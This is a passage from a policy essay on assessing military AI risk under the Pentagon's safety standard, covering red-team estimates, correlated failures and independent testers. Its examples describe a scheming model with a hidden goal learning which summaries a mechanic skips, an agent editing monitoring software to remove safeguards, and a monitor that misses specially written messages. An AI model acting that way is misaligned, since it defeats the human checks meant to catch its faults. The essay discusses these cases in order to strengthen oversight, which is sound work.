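A better method would multiply the chance that the model would make a serious attempt by the chance that the agency's controls would miss it. A red team playing the part of the model could estimate the second number, which might be 1 in 20. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the first, and the result depends almost entirely on it:

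| Assumed chance of a serious attempt | Chance of harm | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 | Occasional | High |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Remote | Serious |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 20 million | Improbable | Medium |

The engineer can therefore fill in the severity but not the probability. Without the probability, the agency doesn't even know whether the programme manager can accept the risk or whether the most senior official has to decide.

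Khlaaf ran into the same difficulty in 2023. She recommended MIL-STD-882E as a basis for assessing AI, but wrote that AI failures could not be quantified in the way that failures of other systems have been, and left estimating their likelihood to later research. Her example is a language model whose biased answers harm some groups more than others. She rated the severity critical and the probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Researchers could improve on that estimate by sampling a model's output, because biased answers are common enough to count, but they can't do this for a harm that may never have happened.

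Even a good estimate of the risk from one system would not show how many systems could fail together. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a different machine, and each machine has an independent 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault. About ten offices will have a faulty one. If the offices all use copies of one model with a 1 per cent chance of a hidden goal, most likely none has a problem, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, and the matrix would rate each office's risk the same, even though only the copies could all fail on the same day.

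### Deciding without a number

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that general-purpose models must meet established risk thresholds, as other systems used in safety-critical and defence work must. They say a model should not be used for that work if nobody can show that it meets such a threshold. The Pentagon's standard partly supports them, since its guidance says that insufficient evidence about software "should be assessed as risk".

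Others would judge risk on grounds other than a number. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and note that safety engineers and alignment researchers both accept qualitative arguments. Requiring a number in every case would also be stricter than aviation, where regulators accept flight software largely because its developers followed rigorous methods. AI developers can't simply claim the same treatment, though, because many of those methods do not transfer to machine learning.

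For software, the Pentagon's standard starts with the severity of a possible accident and the degree of control the software has over it, rather than with probability. Engineers combine the two to determine how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software. The guidance also suggests rating a software defect partly by how many independent safeguards would still stand between it and a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high if none remain, serious with one, medium with two and low with three.

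The office that wants a model to summarise maintenance logs could use this method. A fault marked critical goes unnoticed only if both the conventional program and the mechanic miss it, so there are two safeguards and the risk is medium. Only the mechanic can catch an unmarked fault, so the risk is serious. If a scheming model learned which summaries the mechanic skips, the mechanic would no longer be a safeguard independent of the model, and the risk would be high.

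The office could restore the mechanic's independence by randomly choosing which summaries to check after the model has written them. A sample is still a weak safeguard for the summaries it leaves out, so the mechanic should perhaps read the full log of any aircraft about to make a long flight over water. The office can tell that these changes help without knowing the probability of scheming.

Counting safeguards is a reasonable way to approve a narrow use like this one, because people can inspect the safeguards without knowing what the model has learned. It works badly for an agent that can edit the monitoring software, since one action could remove several safeguards at once. For that agent the strict conclusion is more convincing, at least until its developers can prevent it from tampering with the safeguards.

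### The cost of waiting

Refusing to deploy a system can also cause harm. Suppose two navy divers die each year clearing mines by hand, and the mine-hunter is estimated to cause one death every ten years. Another six months of testing would then mean about one more diver's death. If the mine-hunter will serve for ten years, even testing that removed all its risk would save only about one life, so the delay is hard to justify. But if the estimate is too low by a factor of 30, the mine-hunter will kill three people a year, more than diving does, and six months of testing would be well worth it to discover the error.

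In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon made this comparison for the whole department and judged moving too slowly to be riskier than "imperfect alignment". The statement gives no estimate of either risk. It is easy to accept for software that drafts routine emails, where mistakes do little harm and staff can correct them. For a system that selects targets, the harm from waiting depends on what the enemy is doing, and the harm from imperfect alignment depends on what the system has learned, so one statement can't settle the size of both risks for every programme.

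Khlaaf and Myers West reject the idea that an arms race with China justifies lower standards. They argue that haste could weaken the United States by filling its armed forces with systems that an enemy can exploit. This is a good argument against treating speed and security as opposites. In 2025 they also doubted that AI had shown much definable military success. That doubt is harder to maintain in cyber operations, where a delay may now leave an enemy with better tools, but a commander cannot work out from this how much extra risk to accept to avoid the delay.

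The risks also fall on different people. Delaying a mine-hunter leaves divers at risk, while fielding it early puts part of the risk on small-boat owners, who never agreed to it. Starr's argument applies here too, because the navy's engineers cannot calculate how much one group should risk for the other.

### Independence and the power to sign

The officials who accept risk in a Pentagon programme are not independent of it. A programme manager who accepts a medium risk is also responsible for the schedule and the budget. DOT&E, the operational test office, is independent by law but does not decide whether to accept the risk. The arrangement relies on DOT&E giving those officials and Congress an honest account before they decide.

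DOT&E has considerable power over what gets tested. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, it can put any programme on its oversight list at any time, for reasons such as cost, strong congressional interest or importance in war. The Director could in principle use this power to examine a language model that commanders had come to depend on.

The law protects the Director's right to report an unwelcome result, but the office also needs enough staff to find such results. After the 2025 cuts, it had 45 staff for 173 programmes, or nearly four programmes per person.

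Congress gave the Pentagon more assessment duties in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Section 1533 requires a team from across the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Section 1535 creates a steering committee to consider more advanced AI and its risks, and section 6603 gives the intelligence agencies their own AI assessment duties. These provisions could fill part of the gap left by a test manual that excludes generative AI. But the team and the committee belong to the department whose systems they will assess, so they do not replace an independent tester.

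AI laboratories have begun to give outsiders internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

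OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators may see more of a model than DOT&E sees of some weapons. The public can also read their reports, whereas DOT&E took its own off its website in August. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates their power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR works under an agreement with the company and can only report what it finds.

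Even a narrow redaction can remove what a buyer most needs to know. Suppose METR discovers that a laboratory's monitor misses messages written in a certain way. Publishing the method would help attackers, so the laboratory has a good reason to redact it. But an air force that relies on the monitor needs that detail to decide whether it can accept the risk. Defence testers send classified reports to people who are cleared to read them. A military buyer could similarly require in its contract that the official who signs for the risk sees the unredacted report.
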